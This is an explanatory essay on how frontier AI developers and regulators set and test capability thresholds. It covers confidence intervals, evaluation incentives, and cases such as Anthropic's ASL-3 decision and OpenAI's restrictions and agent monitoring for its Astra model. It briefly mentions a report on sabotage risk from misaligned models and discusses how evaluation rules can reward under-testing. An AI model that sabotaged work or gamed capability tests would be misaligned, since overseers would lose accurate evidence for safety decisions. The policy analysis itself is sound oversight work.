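Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, agree to include a safety margin when they decide whether a systemic risk is acceptable. The margin must reflect uncertainty in the assessment, including the possibility that testers did not elicit a model's full capability. The Code leaves the size of the margin to the developer.

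*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the policies of twelve companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. No company scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe". Some policies have changed since, but a threshold still needs a measurable position before anyone can show that a result lies on one side of it or straddles it.

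### Levels that rule a capability in or out

In STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, McCaslin and colleagues ask evaluators to state which scores would be strong evidence that a capability is present or absent, and whether they chose those scores before the test. In their worked example, the evaluators preregistered a threshold of 60%, the average score of science undergraduates. A lower score is strong evidence that the model cannot troubleshoot laboratory work like an expert. A score of 60% or more is only minor evidence that it can, and calls for further testing.

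The two outcomes differ because the test is easier than the real work. Failing an easy test suggests that a model lacks the ability, but passing it does not establish that the model has it. A score of 90% leaves the model's ability as undetermined as a score of 61% does. The evaluator would need a harder test to show that the model has the ability.

STREAM does not specify whether to compare the score or the upper limit of its confidence interval with the threshold. If the threshold were 60% on a test of 48 right-or-wrong questions, a model could answer at most 23 (48%) correctly for its one-sided 95% upper limit to be below the threshold. A score of 55% would therefore rule the capability out if the score were used for the comparison, but not if the upper limit were used.

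The choice of summary figure can matter as much. The standard also gives sample wording for a model that averages 47.3% but reaches 68.8% in its best run. If the 60% level applied to that test, the average would fall below it and the best run would exceed it. McCaslin and colleagues note that the maximum may deserve more weight in tests of dangerous capabilities, because a single harmful answer can be enough. The evaluator should decide in advance which figure to use.

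### METR's time horizons

The interval around a capability estimate can be wide. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In November 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

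If a policy had set a threshold at eight hours, the estimate would have been well below it and the upper limit far above it. METR did not think the upper limit reflected the model's real ability. Its task collection had too few long tasks to show where the model would start to fail. More short tasks would not have helped much, so a policy that requires further testing should specify what kind of test would narrow the range.

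The interval also accounts only for sampling error. In the study of cyber tasks that compared token budgets, a larger budget alone would have moved GPT-5.3 Codex across the same eight-hour threshold.

### Acting without a clear result

Developers have sometimes chosen the more protective option when results did not settle whether a model crossed a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them, because it could not rule out that the model did. Version 2.2 of its policy also described this approach, in which the company adds safeguards while it continues to assess the model.

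OpenAI made a similar decision about a more demanding threshold in August 2026. Based on early tests and expert assessments of its unreleased model Astra, the company concluded that it could not rule out a Critical capability (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, paused internal work that did not meet the new security requirements, and began monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent.

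OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, shows that acting on the upper end can delay development and use considerable computing power even before a model reaches the public. The company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Not all of this was due to the unresolved threshold, since OpenAI was also responding to a security incident involving the company Hugging Face.

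OpenAI's two posts give no test scores or ranges for Astra, so readers cannot tell whether the evidence strongly suggested the capability or only just failed to rule it out. A published range would have helped outsiders judge whether the response was proportionate, although some details of a cyber test could also help attackers.

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the then-current version of its threshold for automated AI research, but said that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to explain the main risks from misaligned models and how it had reduced them. Anthropic published a report on sabotage risk anyway. When a result is unclear, publishing a report is much less burdensome than restricting a model.

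The current threshold depends on the pace of AI progress as well as on what a finished model can do. Under version 3.4 of the policy, one way to meet it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the earlier rate, with automation as a plausible cause of much of the increase. Doubling here means making two years' progress in one, so if AI development had previously gained a factor of 9 each year, it would now have to gain a factor of 81.

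*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in a filing on November 10 that it had met this threshold. The company based the decision on its rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than on observations of current ones. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the previous day, states that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

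As Zinner notes, both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research as a whole. The difference can still matter, because Version 3.4 requires an outside review of some risk reports if they cover a model that has crossed the threshold. A company that has met the threshold only because of what it expects may not yet have such a model. A policy that allows both kinds of verdict should specify which one triggers each duty.

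### What each rule rewards

A rule that acts on the upper end catches more dangerous models but also holds back more harmless ones. The table shows how often a 200-task test with no crashes would clear models with different true success rates, if the tasks are independent:

| True success rate | Cleared if the score is below 20% | Cleared if the upper limit is below 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost always | 99% |
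| 15% | 97% | 62% |
| 20% | 47% | 6% |
| 25% | 4% | About 0.1% |

A model with a true rate of 20% has reached the threshold, yet the score rule clears it almost half the time. The upper-limit rule rarely clears such a model, but it also holds back 38% of models with a true rate of 15%, which counts as harmless under the policy. With 1,000 tasks, the upper-limit rule would hold back less than 1% of these models.

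The rules also give developers different incentives to investigate missing results. When crashes count as failures, rerunning them can only raise the score. A model that solved 36 of 200 tasks, with 10 crashes, scores 18% and passes. If it then solved four of the crashed tasks, its score would rise to 20% and it would fail, so under the score rule its developer does best not to rerun them.

The upper-end rule already counts every crash against the developer by treating it as a success, so rerunning the crashed runs can only lower the upper end. The same is true of checking a doubtful answer key or grader, provided the range already allows for its errors.

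A rule based on the lower end of the feasible set creates the worst incentives. More crashes and smaller tests both make it harder to show that a capability is present, so a developer could avoid crossing the threshold by testing badly.

A weakness of the upper-end rule is that it rewards developers only for reducing the uncertainties that the range includes. A poor harness or a small token budget lowers both the score and the upper end, so a developer benefits from weak elicitation if the range does not have to allow for it. In the 200-task example, allowing a further five points for elicitation would raise the upper end of the feasible set from 19% to 24%, which would give the developer a reason to show that a better harness makes no difference.

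That allowance is hard to set. Without assumptions about elicitation, the upper limit would be 100% and every model would fail, so developers would gain nothing by testing more carefully. The upper-end rule therefore works only if the policy specifies which assumptions developers may use and what evidence must support each one.

### Who should narrow the range

The developer is usually in the best position to narrow the range of possible scores. It has the logs, can easily rerun ten crashed tasks, and gains most from a release. An outside evaluator may not even know that the tasks crashed. This supports requiring a developer to bring the upper limit below the threshold before releasing a model without extra safeguards.

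But a developer that narrows the feasible set on its own also chooses the assumptions. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and another senior officer normally make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The policy suggests that its industry-wide recommendations would work best if third parties judged developers' arguments. Third parties could also set the allowance for weak elicitation, which a developer has an interest in keeping small.

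The burden should be lighter where narrowing the range is expensive and the possible harm is limited. Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work. If no affordable test can bring the whole range to one side of the threshold, the policy may need a different measure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that policymakers be able to change both a threshold's value and the measure it uses. The recommendation is about which companies a law should cover, but it also suits capability tests.

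Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. A rule that acts on the upper end of the feasible set would then penalise whichever company adopted it first. This is a stronger reason to apply the same rule to every leading developer than for a company to act on the score, because a competitor's conduct does not make an uncertain result any safer.

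California's law on frontier AI allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. A regulator who wants to fine a company for releasing a model above its threshold should have to show that the lower limit of the range is above that threshold, as the police do with a speeding driver. Permission to release the model should instead depend on the upper limit. The model in the 200-task example would then need safeguards before release, but its developer would not be fined on that test alone.

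Fines could also discourage clear thresholds. A regulator can check whether a company met a threshold of "below 20%, using the upper 95% limit", but not whether it kept to "acceptable risk". If the law penalises only broken promises, developers have an incentive to make vague ones. Legislators can remove that incentive by requiring every covered developer to state a measurable threshold, which figure will be compared with it, and what happens while a result is undetermined.
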